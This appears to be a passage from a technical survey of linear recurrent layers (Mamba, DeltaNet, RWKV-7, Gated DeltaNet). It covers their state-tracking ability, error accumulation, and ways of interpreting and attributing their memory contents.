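| Mamba | [0, 1] | 0% | 10% |
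| Mamba | [−1, 1] | 100% | 24% |
| DeltaNet | [0, 1] | 2% | 31% |
| DeltaNet | [−1, 1] | 100% | 97% |

Negative eigenvalues were enough for both Mamba and DeltaNet to solve parity, but only DeltaNet, which can also combine reflections into rotations, came close to solving the arithmetic task. On swaps of five objects, one DeltaNet layer with the wider eigenvalue range learned the task fully. Five DeltaNet layers with the usual range worked only slightly beyond the training length, and Mamba did poorly with either range.

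The benefit for ordinary text is less clear. At 1.3 billion parameters, DeltaNet with the wider range predicted code and mathematics better, but it averaged 52.4% on standard benchmarks, against 53.1% with the narrower range.

Liang and Song tested the role of rotation in October 2026. They trained one-layer models on parity and on counting modulo 3, using sequences of up to 160 tokens, and tested them on sequences of 224 tokens. The model they label Mamba-3 scored 100% on parity and 95% on counting modulo 3. Mamba-2 scored below 4% on both, and so did Mamba-3 without rotation. Rotating by the same angle at every token did no better, because it also advances the count when the token is a zero.

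The successful parity model learned to rotate one pair of state coordinates by 179.5 degrees at a 1 and 0.5 degrees at a 0. For counting modulo 3, a pair rotated by 119.8 degrees at a 1 and 0.2 degrees at a 0. The rotations at a 1 are almost exactly the half turn and third of a turn that the tasks require.

Liang and Song also trained two variants based on the same spring equation but with enough friction to prevent oscillation. These variants' eigenvectors change with the token, so their transitions generally don't commute. However, their eigenvalues are all positive, and both variants scored below 4% on parity. The successful model's transitions may not have commuted either. Mamba-3's own transitions commute, but Liang and Song describe building all three variants in the spring coordinates, where transitions generally don't. This doesn't affect the conclusion about eigenvalues, because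 order is irrelevant to both tasks.

### Several reflections per token

*DeltaProduct*, by Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, extends DeltaNet to use more than one reflection per token. The layer computes several keys, values and write strengths from each token and applies the delta rule once for each set. The transition is a product of generalized Householder matrices, so it cannot lengthen a vector, as in DeltaNet. Training time for the recurrence grows in proportion to the number of delta-rule steps per token.

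A rearrangement of n objects is a product of at most n − 1 swaps, so n − 1 reflections per token are enough for a single layer. To see how many a model needs in practice, Siems and colleagues trained models on sequences of 128 rearrangements and tested them on sequences of up to 512.

| Rearrangements to track | Reflections per token needed with one layer | Layers needed with one reflection per token |
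|---|---|---|
| all of three objects (S3) | 2 | 3 |
| all of four objects (S4) | 2 | 6 |
| those of five objects that take an even number of swaps (A5) | 2 | 3 |
| all of five objects (S5) | 4 | not achieved with 10 |

The last column gives the number of layers needed to fit sequences of the training length. Models with eigenvalues restricted to [0, 1] failed even at that length, however many steps they took per token, so non-commuting transitions were again not enough on their own.

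Two reflections were enough for four objects, although the general argument allows for three. The 24 rearrangements of four objects correspond to the 24 rotations of a cube, which permute its four long diagonals. Any rotation in three dimensions is a product of two reflections. Siems and colleagues checked whether the trained model used these rotations, and one head appears to have learned them. Both of its write strengths were close to 2 for all 24 rearrangements, and three directions accounted for more than 95% of the variance in its keys.

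Adding layers is a poor substitute for using more reflections per token. In theory, four layers with one reflection per token can track all rearrangements of five objects. But the construction needs a feedforward network that acts as a lookup table with about 3 × 10¹⁷ entries, so it is unsurprising that ten ordinary layers failed to learn the task.

### RWKV-7 and regular languages

Peng and colleagues prove more broadly that for every regular language, there is a four-layer RWKV-7 model that recognizes it. A regular language is any set of texts that a finite automaton can recognize, so the theorem covers every state-tracking problem with finitely many configurations.

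The proof uses two operations, the swap from the cups example and a copy. A copy replaces the content of one key coordinate with that of another, so that a row (p, q) becomes (q, q). Automata need an operation like copying because their rules can merge configurations. A reset, for example, takes every configuration to the same one, which no series of swaps can do. DeltaNet cannot copy in a single transition, because a copy turns (0, 1) into the longer row (1, 1) and DeltaNet's transitions never lengthen a row. RWKV-7 can, because its vector of in-context learning rates lets it remove content from one coordinate and not the other, but this flexibility means its stability is no longer guaranteed.

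For an automaton with n configurations, any transition rule is a product of at most n swaps and copies. An RWKV-7 layer can apply only one swap or copy per token, so the construction divides the text into blocks of n tokens and applies each block's transitions while reading the next block. The first three layers look up swaps and copies equivalent to the previous block, and the fourth applies them one at a time. At the end of the text, a feedforward network looks up the effect of the tokens that the fourth layer hasn't yet processed.

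The theorem assumes lookup tables that grow exponentially with the number of configurations. With 10 different tokens and 5 configurations, the tables need on the order of 10 billion entries. The swaps and copies also require the layer to subtract twice as much as the released RWKV-7 models do.

To remove the second assumption, Peng and colleagues suggest halving the whole transition, since a later normalization step discards the overall size of the output. This requires a decay factor of 0.5, but the formula in the released models keeps every factor above 0.545. At that limit, a swap multiplies the difference between two cups by −0.455 and everything else by 0.545. Relative to everything else, the difference shrinks by about 17% with each swap, and only 16% of it remains after ten. The released models can therefore approximate a few swaps but not an unlimited number. Peng and colleagues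 allow only part of the negative range in their large models because they found training unstable otherwise.

In the RWKV-7 paper's tests on sequences of group elements, RWKV-7 needed fewer layers than transformers, S4 or Mamba, but slightly more than classical recurrent networks.

### Errors that a linear update cannot correct

These theorems establish which rules a layer can represent, but not how long a trained layer can follow a rule before small errors add up. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) shows that this problem affects every layer whose update is linear in the state plus an added write, whether or not its transitions commute.

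Consider a stretch of text that leaves every configuration where it started, such as the same swap twice. Over this stretch, the layer's updates combine into h → Ah + b. If the vectors c and c′ represent two configurations exactly, then Ac + b = c and Ac′ + b = c′. Subtracting gives

A(c − c′) = c − c′.

The layer thus preserves the difference between the two configurations, as it should, but also any error that points in the same direction. A layer that shrank such errors would shrink the difference too.

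For example, Liang and Song measured a turn of 119.78 degrees, which is 0.22 degrees short of a third of a circle. If a single pair of coordinates held the count, the error on a text of only ones would pass 60 degrees after about 270 tokens, and the state would be closer to a wrong answer than to the right one.

Chung and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 60 tokens and recorded the longest test sequence on which accuracy stayed at or above 90%. They tested sequences of up to 1,000 tokens. A dash means the model failed to learn the task.

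| Model | Counting modulo 6, one layer | Counting modulo 6, two layers | Rearranging three objects, one layer | Rearranging three objects, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3 | 100 | 100 | – | 60 |
| Gated DeltaNet | – | 100 | – | 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | 400 | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| classical network with a tanh nonlinearity | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The one-layer results mostly match the theory. Mamba-3 counts because it can rotate, but it fails to track rearrangements because its transitions commute. Gated DeltaNet applies only one reflection per token, which is too few for either task. One exception is a one-layer variant of Mamba with negative eigenvalues, which tracked rearrangements up to 100 tokens although its transitions commute, presumably with the help of its writes.

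Gated DeltaProduct has the transitions it needs for both tasks but stopped tracking the state correctly after a few hundred tokens. The classical network did not, because its nonlinearity can pull a slightly wrong state back towards the correct one. But this nonlinearity also prevents the network from processing tokens in parallel during training, and parallel training is the main advantage of linear recurrent layers.

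## What a fixed basis lets an interpreter measure, and what fails without it

In Mamba-1, the modes of a channel never exchange content, so we can calculate exactly how much each mode contributes to the output on a given text. Bhattacharya used this property to build a measurement tool in July 2026. Delta-rule layers allow only part of this measurement. How serious this limitation is depends on which version of Mamba we compare them with.

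### The contribution of each mode

A Mamba-1 channel reads its state by multiplying each mode by the matching entry of C_t and adding the results. It then multiplies the sum by an output gate g_t, which the layer computes from the token. Mode i therefore contributes

m_{t,i} = g_t C_{t,i} h_{t,i}

to the output at token t. The full output is the sum of these contributions plus a term that comes straight from the current input and doesn't involve the state.

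If we remove some modes, the output at each token changes by the sum of their contributions. Squaring this change and adding it up over a stretch of text gives the total error. Multiplying out the square leaves one product for every pair of removed modes, so we only need the numbers

G_{ij} = Σ_t m_{t,i} m_{t,j}.

These form the Gram matrix G of the contributions. The error from removing any set of modes is the sum of G_{ij} over all i and j in the set. A channel with 16 modes has 65,536 possible sets, but because G is symmetric, 136 of its entries are enough to compute the error for every set.

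Suppose that over three tokens one mode contributes (1, −1, 0) and another contributes (−1, 1, 1). Removing only the first gives a total squared error of 2, and removing only the second gives 3. Their dot product is −2, so removing both gives 2 + 3 + 2(−2) = 1. Because the two modes largely cancel, a method that scored each one separately and added the scores would overestimate the error from removing the pair.

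The instrument relies on the fixed eigenbasis. Because the basis is fixed, holding one mode at zero doesn't change the others, so removing a mode from the memory has the same effect on the layer's output as ignoring it during reading.

Bhattacharya checked the calculation against running models. In the Mamba-1 family, the contributions added up to the reference output with a relative error of at most 2.3 × 10⁻⁷. Bhattacharya then removed modes from the running layers of five models, in 4,464 configurations. The predicted error typically differed from the measured one by about one part in a million, and never by more than 36 parts in a million. This accuracy applies within a layer. Removing modes also changes the inputs of later layers, so Bhattacharya measured the effect on the whole model's predictions separately.

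### The important modes change with the text

Bhattacharya used the instrument to test whether a layer relies on the same modes for every text. The test removed half of the modes and used 1,024-token stretches of English prose, code and technical writing. A fixed selection kept the modes that had contributed most on a separate set of texts, while a fresh selection chose the modes again for each text. In the most affected layer of each model, the fresh selection's error was only 44% to 57% of the fixed selection's. The models ranged from 130 million parameters to the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba and included two Mamba-2 models. Other layers varied less, and the last layers of the smaller Mamba-1 models relied on nearly the same modes for every text.

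The comparison favours the fresh selection, which was made using the same text it is tested on. A second measure gave weaker support. In all 368 layers, the sets of important modes differed more between kinds of text than within one kind, but typically by only 15% to 32%. In a pilot, the ratio of the two differences was 1.28, below the target of 1.5 that Bhattacharya had set in advance.

To find the cause, Bhattacharya held each token-dependent signal at its average and repeated the measurement. The table gives the error from choosing modes for each text as a fraction of the error from a fixed selection, so a value of 1 would mean that choosing them for each text brings no benefit.

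| Signal held at its average | Mamba-1, 130M | Mamba-2, 130M | Mamba-2, 780M |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| write vector B_t | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| read vector C_t | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| step size Δ_t | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Holding B_t constant removes most of the variation, while holding the step size Δ_t constant removes almost none. This makes sense because B_t can change which modes each write goes to, whereas Δ_t scales a channel's writes to all modes equally and favours some modes over others only through their decay.

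The slow modes vary most in whether they are important. Bhattacharya scored each mode from 0, if it was always or never important, to 1, if it was important half the time. The fastest modes scored about 0.28 and the slowest tenth 0.78. Slow modes accumulate writes over a long stretch, so their content depends heavily on the preceding text.

Choosing modes in advance is harder. In a 130-million-parameter model, Bhattacharya chose the modes on the first half of each text and measured a perplexity of 11.69 on the second half, compared with 12.19 for the fixed selection and 10.37 for the complete model. Choosing on the second half itself gave 10.14, so choosing on the first half achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain over the fixed selection. The important modes had changed within a few hundred tokens.

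The important modes can differ from text to text, but a fixed eigenbasis makes them comparable because a channel's fifth mode, for example, is the same quantity on every text.

### A key coordinate has no lifetime of its own

A Mamba-1 mode has a half-life, measured in its channel's accumulated step size, but a key coordinate in DeltaNet has none, because its change also depends on the other coordinates in its row. For example, before the layer writes anything new, a token with the key (0.6, 0.8) and β = 1 changes the state row (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48) and the row (1, 1) to (0.16, −0.12). The first coordinate keeps 64% of its value in one row and 16% in the other. In the row (0, 1), it changes from 0 to −0.48.

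This matters only if key coordinates are worth describing individually, and DeltaNet's recurrence gives no reason to think they are. Nazari and Rusch (2026), in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, prove that keys and queries can also be rotated together in the recurrences of DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet without changing the output, so half-lives for their coordinates would depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

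The layer's elementwise nonlinearity and short convolution do depend on the axes. The convolution combines each key coordinate with its values at the previous few tokens, using separate weights for each coordinate. Both steps affect how the layer builds a key, but not how the memory fades.

The stored content also needs far fewer than 128 directions. In a DeltaNet model with 370 million parameters, Nazari and Rusch estimated that a state effectively uses about 7 on average, dividing its total squared size by the squared size of its strongest direction. A few well-chosen directions may describe such a memory better than its coordinates do.

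In Gated DeltaNet, a head as a whole still has a lifetime, because the product of the decay gates limits how much old content can remain. Kimi Delta Attention and RWKV-7 have a separate gate for each coordinate, but these gates don't give each coordinate its own lifetime, because the delta rule still moves content between coordinates.

### Deleting one coordinate alters the others

The output of a delta-rule memory, S_t q_t, is still an exact sum of contributions, each a column of S_t multiplied by the matching entry of the query q_t. The Gram matrix of these contributions would give the exact error in the output, before normalization, from ignoring any set of columns during reading.

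Deleting a column from the memory is a different intervention. Suppose a row of the state is (1, 1) and we set its first coordinate to zero. When a token with the key (0.6, 0.8) arrives, the intact row becomes (0.16, −0.12), while the edited row (0, 1) becomes (−0.48, 0.36). The first coordinate is no longer zero, and the second is 0.36 instead of −0.12, so an experiment meant to test only the first coordinate would change both.

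We can still calculate the effect of the edit exactly within the edited layer. The layer's keys, values and gates don't depend on its state, so the new writes are the same in both runs and cancel when we subtract one state from the other. The difference starts as (−1, 0) and is multiplied by each later transition, so we need all of those transitions to calculate it, whereas in Mamba-1 it would stay in the deleted mode and shrink as the clock advances. Beyond the edited layer, we have no exact formula for either architecture.

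In a more drastic intervention, Nazari and Rusch permanently removed half of the coordinates from both keys and queries. After brief fine-tuning, a 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet model averaged 58.0% on standard benchmarks, compared with 59.4% for the original. But on texts of 4,000 tokens, its score for finding a planted sentence fell from 81.3% to 61.9%. The hybrid Qwen3.5 9B still scored 100% on this task when its recurrent layers were reduced in the same way, probably because its attention layers can look the sentence up directly. Damage to long-range memory can therefore go unnoticed in benchmark averages, and tests on a hybrid may not detect it at all.

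Coordinates also matter in models with a fixed eigenbasis. Removing half of them from a 7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model raised perplexity from 14.5 to 16.7, even with the best method for choosing which to remove. That model wasn't fine-tuned, so the two results don't show which architecture tolerates deletion better.

### Survival depends on the keys that follow

In Mamba-1, we can calculate how much of a write remains in each mode from the sum of the step sizes Δ since that write. In DeltaNet, how much remains depends on the keys of later tokens and their write strengths β. For example, an item stored at the key (1, 0) survives any number of tokens with perpendicular keys, but a single token with the same key and β = 1 replaces it.

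The order of the keys can also matter. For example, three later tokens, all with β = 1, might have keys in the same plane as the item's key, at 60, 120 and 150 degrees to it. If we leave out the values these tokens write, a query at the item's key still returns 19% of the item's value when the keys arrive in the order 150, 120, 60. The query returns nothing if the order is 120, 150, 60, because the last two keys are perpendicular and together erase everything stored in that plane.

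This means we can't predict survival without the intervening text, but we can measure it on a given text by recording every key and write strength and multiplying the transitions. The result can be more informative than Mamba's. When an item disappears from a DeltaNet memory, we can look for the later tokens that displaced it, whereas a large step in Mamba-1 fades everything in the channel.

In DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, every transition is symmetric, so reversing the order of all the tokens after an item doesn't change how much a query at the item's own key retrieves. If only two tokens follow the item, their order therefore makes no difference to that query, although it does affect what other queries return.

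### The eigenvalues of single steps do not give long-run decay

*MIRA* (Luo, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) describes recurrent models by their poles, a signal-processing term that here means the eigenvalues of a single transition. If the transition were the same at every token, the poles would determine how stored content fades. In Mamba-1 they still determine this when the transition varies, because each mode's eigenvalues multiply separately across tokens.

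In DeltaNet, transitions with the same eigenvalues can erase very different amounts of old content. With 128 tokens, β = 1 and a key space of 128 dimensions, every transition has one eigenvalue of 0 and 127 of 1. If all the tokens share a key, the old content in the other 127 directions survives intact. If all the keys are perpendicular to one another, none of the old content survives.

Luo and colleagues list DeltaNet's poles as real numbers between 0 and 1, and argue that models with only real poles have trouble representing oscillations. For Mamba-1, this restriction applies to any stretch of text, because the product of its transitions also has only positive real eigenvalues. But the product of several DeltaNet transitions can have complex eigenvalues. If three tokens have keys at 0, 60 and 120 degrees and β = 0.8, each transition has eigenvalues 0.2 and 1 in the plane of the keys, while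 their product has eigenvalues 0.07 ± 0.05i. Repeating these three tokens would make old content oscillate as it faded, but the oscillation would be hard to use because the content would shrink to about 9% of its size with every repetition.

Some properties of single steps do carry over to long texts, such as the product of all the eigenvalues. In the plane of the last example, this product is 0.2 for each token and 0.2³ = 0.008 for the three tokens together, whatever the angles between the keys.

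The limit on growth is more useful, and Siems and colleagues also rely on it to keep DeltaProduct stable. With β between 0 and 2, new writes can enlarge the state, but no sequence of DeltaNet transitions can enlarge its old content. RWKV-7 has no such limit, so the eigenvalues of its single steps may not show whether a memory shrinks or grows.

### Mamba-2 had no special coordinates to lose

The comparison so far has mostly been with Mamba-1, which is the least favourable comparison for delta-rule models. Rochau places Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 in the same class, but only in Mamba-1 does the fixed eigenbasis determine which axes an interpreter should use. Mamba-2 is also the more realistic alternative to Gated DeltaNet, because Nvidia's current models use it.

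| | Mamba-1 channel | Mamba-2 head | Gated DeltaNet head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does decay single out coordinates? | yes, if their rates differ | no | no |
| Does stored content keep its direction? | only if its modes decay at the same rate | yes | only if later keys are parallel or perpendicular to it |
| What determines how much survives? | the summed step sizes and the mode | the summed step sizes | the gates, the keys and their order |
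| Does deleting a coordinate leave the others unchanged? | yes | yes | not in general |

Unlike Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet does not keep stored items in fixed directions. Suppose both hold an item at the key (1, 0), and the next token has a decay factor of 0.9 and a key 60 degrees away. In Mamba-2, the item's address becomes (0.9, 0), which is weaker but points in the same direction. In Gated DeltaNet with β = 1, it becomes (0.675, −0.39). A query at the original key now returns 67.5% of the item's value, and a query at (0, 1), which returned nothing before, returns −39% of it. The other differences from Mamba-2 in the table follow from this change in direction.

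In Mamba-1, the direction of stored content also changes if the content is spread over several modes, shifting towards those that decay more slowly. This shift can be predicted from the accumulated step sizes, whereas in Gated DeltaNet the change in direction depends on later keys.

In Bhattacharya's results for Mamba-2, the contributions of the coordinates still add up exactly until a normalization step after the readout mixes them. But rotating B_t and C_t together would change these contributions without changing the recurrence's output. The Mamba-2 figures therefore describe the coordinates in which the developers wrote the layer.

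### Independent decay does not imply a single meaning

Even in Mamba-1, knowing exactly how a mode behaves doesn't reveal what it represents. If a layer adds 1 to the same mode for an opening bracket and for a number, we can't tell from the mode's value which one occurred, even if we know its half-life exactly. A concept can also be spread over several modes, so that no single mode represents it.

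Studies of what Mamba stores have mostly found readable content in combinations of coordinates. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) trained a simplified one-layer model to memorize pairs of symbols and return the second symbol when given the first. The raw state looked random, but using the model's own weights to translate it back into symbols revealed a table of the stored pairs. The paper compares the state to a hash table, which scatters entries by a rule instead of giving each one a labelled place. Because the model had no decay, nothing in its recurrence favoured one basis over another, so the experiment doesn't show whether different decay rates would give individual modes a meaning.

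In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) examined pretrained language models, whose memories do decay. For each layer, they estimated how a small change anywhere in the state would affect the model's final representation, averaged this over 1,000 texts, and used the result to translate states into words. One prompt asked which country lies north of the state that contains the Space Needle. The prompt never mentions Seattle, but in one layer of Mamba-2, "Seattle" was the top-ranked word from "Space Needle" to the end of the prompt.

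After lists of 80 words, the method recovered an average of 18.7 words from Mamba-1 states and 18.6 from Mamba-2 states. If readable content depended on distinguished coordinates, we would expect the method to recover more words from Mamba-1. The results show no such advantage, but this isn't a controlled test because the two models differ in other ways.

The method does depend on coordinates that stay consistent across texts, since it applies one averaged translation to all of them. When Wang and Reid shuffled the state's coordinates before translating, the score for recovering the unstated step in questions like the one about the Space Needle fell from 0.679 to 0.431. These scores are for a readout that combines the state with the representation passed between layers. A basis can therefore be useful as a shared reference frame even if none of its axes has a meaning of its own.

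The directions also affect behaviour, within limits. Wang and Reid edited both the state and the representation between layers, which put a chosen concept among Mamba-2's five most likely next words in 333 of 335 trials. But when a question required a further step of reasoning from the edited concept, the models often just named the concept.

Other studies show that results depend heavily on how one reads the state. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) averaged the final state of a 130-million-parameter Mamba over its 16 modes and tried to classify sentences from the averaged vectors. Vectors for unrelated sentences pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. A classifier for identifying grammatical sentences gave the same answer for all 1,043 sentences.

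But Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, trained a decoder to reconstruct the input text from the memory of a Mamba model of the same size. Its score for word overlap with the original was 98.6 out of 100 for 4 tokens, 85.0 for 128 and 66.6 for 256. The memory held a lot of information about the text, so the averaging may have hidden much of it. The decoder systematically left out numbers, omitting 50.8% of them, though this fell to 22.7% with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. We can't tell from these results which modes retain the information.

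In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a 130-million-parameter Mamba that respond most strongly to its step-size updates. Disturbing those parts badly damaged factual recall, raising perplexity on questions about capital cities from 40 to 231. But they selected 668 of the 768 candidate parts, so the selection doesn't locate a particular fact. The candidates also weren't the modes of the recurrence.

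The most direct evidence about modes comes from Bhattacharya, who trained a linear classifier to label text as prose, code or technical writing based on how much each mode in a layer contributed. Its accuracy averaged 99.7% across layers, so the pattern of contributions reflects the kind of text. Bhattacharya cautions that these three kinds are easy to separate, and the test doesn't link any single mode to one of them.

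## Reading delta-rule memory by its writes

Delta-rule memory generally has no fixed coordinates, but we can describe its state exactly by listing what each token wrote. In Gated DeltaNet, each token adds one piece to the state. That piece keeps its content and address for the rest of the text, and only the decay gates shrink it. What each token adds still depends on what the memory already held.

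### The state as a sum of corrected writes

Gated DeltaNet decays its state and then adds a correction at the current key. This correction is the corrected write,

u_t = β_t(v_t − α_t S_{t−1}k_t),

and the update becomes

S_t = α_t S_{t−1} + u_t k_tᵀ.

The matrix I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ no longer appears, because u_t now includes the erasure. Only a number multiplies the old state. Let γ_t = α_1α_2 … α_t be the product of all the gates so far. Starting from an empty memory, the state and the output are

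S_t = Σ_i (γ_t/γ_i) u_i k_iᵀ,  o_t = Σ_i (γ_t/γ_i)(k_iᵀq_t) u_i.

The ratio γ_t/γ_i is the product of the gates after token i. Yang and colleagues derived the version without decay to train DeltaNet efficiently, and *Gated Delta Networks* added the gates.

A Mamba-2 head has the same form, with plain values in place of the corrected writes. For any query, we can list how much each earlier token contributes to the output, as an attention map does for a transformer. The weights use only dot products between keys and queries, so rotating both together leaves the list unchanged. The formula also needs no inverse, unlike the rewriting that turns every transition into the identity, so it still holds when β = 1 and the layer erases a direction completely.

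*SWGDN* (2026) points out that decay changes how much the correction step has to write. Suppose the memory already returns exactly v at a key, and the same key and value arrive again with β = 1. Without decay, the layer writes nothing, but a gate of 0.9 shrinks the memory so that it returns 0.9v, and the layer writes 0.1v to bring it back to v.

Repetition also shrinks the writes. If a key and value recur with β = 0.5 and no decay, the corrected writes are 0.5v, 0.25v, 0.125v and so on. This may help explain a result in *Gated Delta Networks*, which tested whether models could recall a fact planted in a long text. DeltaNet scored 98.8% at 8,000 tokens when the filler was repetitive, but 18.6% at 4,000 tokens when the filler came from essays and the fact was a number.

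That result also shows that the size of a term in the formula doesn't tell us how much of an item a query can still retrieve. DeltaNet has no decay gate, so its terms never shrink, yet the model often fails to retrieve the fact. For example, if a layer writes 5 at a key and later replaces it with 1, the corrected writes are 5 and −4. The first term remains in the sum at full size, but the second cancels most of it.

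### Kimi Delta Attention and RWKV-7

With Kimi Delta Attention's separate gates for each key coordinate, the corrected write is u_t = β_t(v_t − S_{t−1}Diag(α_t)k_t), and the state is

S_t = Σ_i u_i k_iᵀ Diag(α_{i+1} ⊙ … ⊙ α_t).

The content u_i still never changes direction. The address changes direction only because its coordinates shrink at different rates along fixed axes. For example, a token with gates (0.9, 0.6) turns the address (0.6, 0.8) into (0.54, 0.48). After ten such tokens, the address is about (0.21, 0.005), which lies almost entirely along the first axis. We can predict this drift from the gates alone, as in gated linear attention.

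Each coordinate of a single term therefore has its own lifetime, but a key coordinate of the whole state does not, because later corrections add new content to it in amounts that depend on the rest of the state.

Gated DeltaNet-2 also adds one term per token at the address k_t, but its separate gates change the content to g_t ⊙ v_t − S_{t−1}Diag(α_t)(b_t ⊙ k_t). During training, Hatamizadeh and colleagues divide the accumulated decay out of the state within each short chunk of text. This leaves a delta rule without decay, whose writing and erasing keys are rescaled in opposite ways.

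RWKV-7 needs two terms per token because it erases at one address and writes at another. Separating the decay from the rest of its update gives

S_t = S_{t−1}Diag(w_t) − (S_{t−1}κ̂_t)(a_t ⊙ κ̂_t)ᵀ + v_t k̃_tᵀ.

The second term removes what the memory returned at the removal key, and the third writes the new value. The two terms merge into one only when their addresses, a_t ⊙ κ̂_t and k̃_t, are parallel, and in general they are not. Later decay shrinks both terms along the fixed axes.

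One advantage of the extra term for an interpreter is that it separates the write v_t k̃_tᵀ, which doesn't depend on the layer's memory, from the removal, which does. In Gated DeltaNet, u_t combines the two.

### Each corrected write depends on all earlier tokens

Substituting the sum for the state into the definition of the corrected write gives

u_t = β_t(v_t − Σ_{i<t} (γ_t/γ_i)(k_iᵀk_t) u_i).

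Every earlier token whose key overlaps with k_t affects u_t, and each earlier corrected write in turn depends on the tokens before it. Consider three tokens with keys at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, β = 1 and no decay. The third corrected write is

u_3 = v_3 − 0.5v_2 + 0.75v_1.

The first value contributes 0.5 through the overlap of the first and third keys and another 0.25 through the second token. These coefficients now include the effect of token order, which previously appeared in the transitions because they do not commute.

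If we run the layer one token at a time, each corrected write needs only one extra read of the memory, so calculating the writes is not the main difficulty. Yang and colleagues' training algorithm computes them in chunks, usually of 64 or 128 tokens, because calculating all of them directly from the formula takes time that grows with the square of the text's length.

Corrected writes are hard to interpret because they depend on the earlier text, so two tokens with the same key and value can have different corrected writes. A corrected write near zero may mean that β_t was near zero, or that the memory already held the token's value. Anyone labelling corrected writes across many texts would have to distinguish these cases, for instance by also recording β_t and the old content at the key.

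*Linear Attention Architectures* suggests that DeltaNet's write error, v_t − S_{t−1}k_t, may be less useful outside its own layer. The researchers passed the error to the next layer as an adjustment to the value it should store, but this didn't improve on matched models. They then tried adding signals to the representation passed between layers. Adding the write value slightly lowered validation loss for both DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, while adding the write error didn't help. One possible reason is that an error is informative only together with the memory that produced it.

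### Two exact attributions of the same output

Corrected writes aren't the only exact way to divide a state among tokens. We can also follow each original value through the later transitions:

S_t = Σ_i β_i v_i k_iᵀ A_{i+1} … A_t, where A_j = α_j(I − β_j k_j k_jᵀ).

Yang and colleagues give both sums for DeltaNet, and Peng and colleagues write the RWKV-7 state as the second sum. The two sums always produce the same state, but a token's credit can differ greatly between them.

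Let the keys be k = (1, 0) and k′ = (0.5, 0.866), which are 60 degrees apart. Each value is the single number 1, β = 1, and there is no decay. After the first token, the state is the row (1, 0). Reading it at k′ returns 0.5, so the corrected write for the second token is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The state becomes (1, 0) + 0.5k′ = (1.25, 0.433), and reading it at k′ now returns 1.

If we add up corrected writes, the first token contributes 1 times the overlap of 0.5, and the second contributes 0.5 times 1, so each token gets a credit of 0.5. If we follow the original values instead, the second transition erases everything the first token stored along the second key, so the first token's credit is 0 and the second's is 1.

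Reversing the tokens changes the state to (1, 0.866). Reading at k′ returns 1.25 instead of 1. The table gives the credits for both orders and for two texts in which both tokens have the same key.

| Tokens, in order | Reading | Credit by corrected writes | Credit by original values |
|---|---|---|---|
| value 1 at k, value 1 at k′; read at k′ | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 1 |
| value 1 at k′, value 1 at k; read at k′ | 1.25 | 1 and 0.25 | 0.75 and 0.5 |
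| value 1 at k, value 1 at k; read at k | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| value 5 at k, value 1 at k; read at k | 1 | 5 and −4 | 0 and 1 |

The third row, where a text states the same fact twice, is the most awkward case. All the credit goes to the first statement if we use corrected writes, and to the second if we use original values.

Each set of credits corresponds to a different intervention. In the first row, if we set the first token's value to 0 before the layer processes it, the second token writes 1 instead of 0.5. The reading stays at 1, which matches the first token's credit of 0 by original values. If we instead subtract the first token's term, u_1k_1ᵀ, from the finished state, the reading falls to 0.5.

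The second token shows the same difference. Setting its value to 0 while still letting it erase reduces the reading to 0, whereas skipping its whole update reduces it only to 0.5. Anyone reporting an attribution for a delta-rule layer should therefore state which intervention it describes.

Both methods hold the keys and gates fixed. In a trained model, changing a word also changes its key, its gates and the inputs to later layers, so neither method's credits measure the word's full effect on the output.

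### Replacing a write with a dictionary entry

The sums above divide a memory by token but don't show what its contents mean. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) looked for recurring kinds of content with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal numbers from a few entries of a large dictionary. The entries, called atoms, are matrices p rᵀ, where p is a direction in value space and r is a direction in key space. Atoms have the same rank-one form as writes, so one atom can replace one write.

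In the main experiments, Young recorded the Gated DeltaNet states of Qwen3.5-0.8B on 5,000 web passages of 1,024 tokens and trained dictionaries of 2,048 atoms, with 32 active at a time. In the layer 9 head that Young studied most closely, only 316 atoms remained in use. A rank-one atom has 256 parameters, compared with 16,384 for an unrestricted matrix of the same size. The rank-one restriction raised the reconstruction error by no more than about 8% in layers 1 and 9, but it made the error 1.75 times as large in layer 17.

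Young tested whether the model could use an atom in place of its own write, which good reconstruction alone doesn't show. At tokens where the dictionary was active, Young subtracted the layer's write β_t v_t k_tᵀ from the state, added the strongest atom at the strength the autoencoder gave it, and continued the calculation. Young then measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from the original ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if they are identical. Each replacement was compared with two controls, one that deleted the write without replacing it and one that replaced it with a random atom at the same strength.

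Over 4,851 positions in three layers, the atom disturbed the predictions less than deletion did in 92.4% of cases. In 89.5%, the atom disturbed them least and the random atom most. The 15 active heads of layer 9 averaged 89.3%, so the result wasn't peculiar to one head.

Atoms restored the predictions better in layer 9 than in layers 1 and 17. In layer 9, the median divergence was 0.40 with the atom, 1.09 with the write deleted and 2.02 with the random atom. The atom's median was thus 63% below that of deletion, compared with only 27% and 29% below in layers 1 and 17. Most atoms are therefore better than deleting the write, but in those two layers they are poor copies of the writes they replace.

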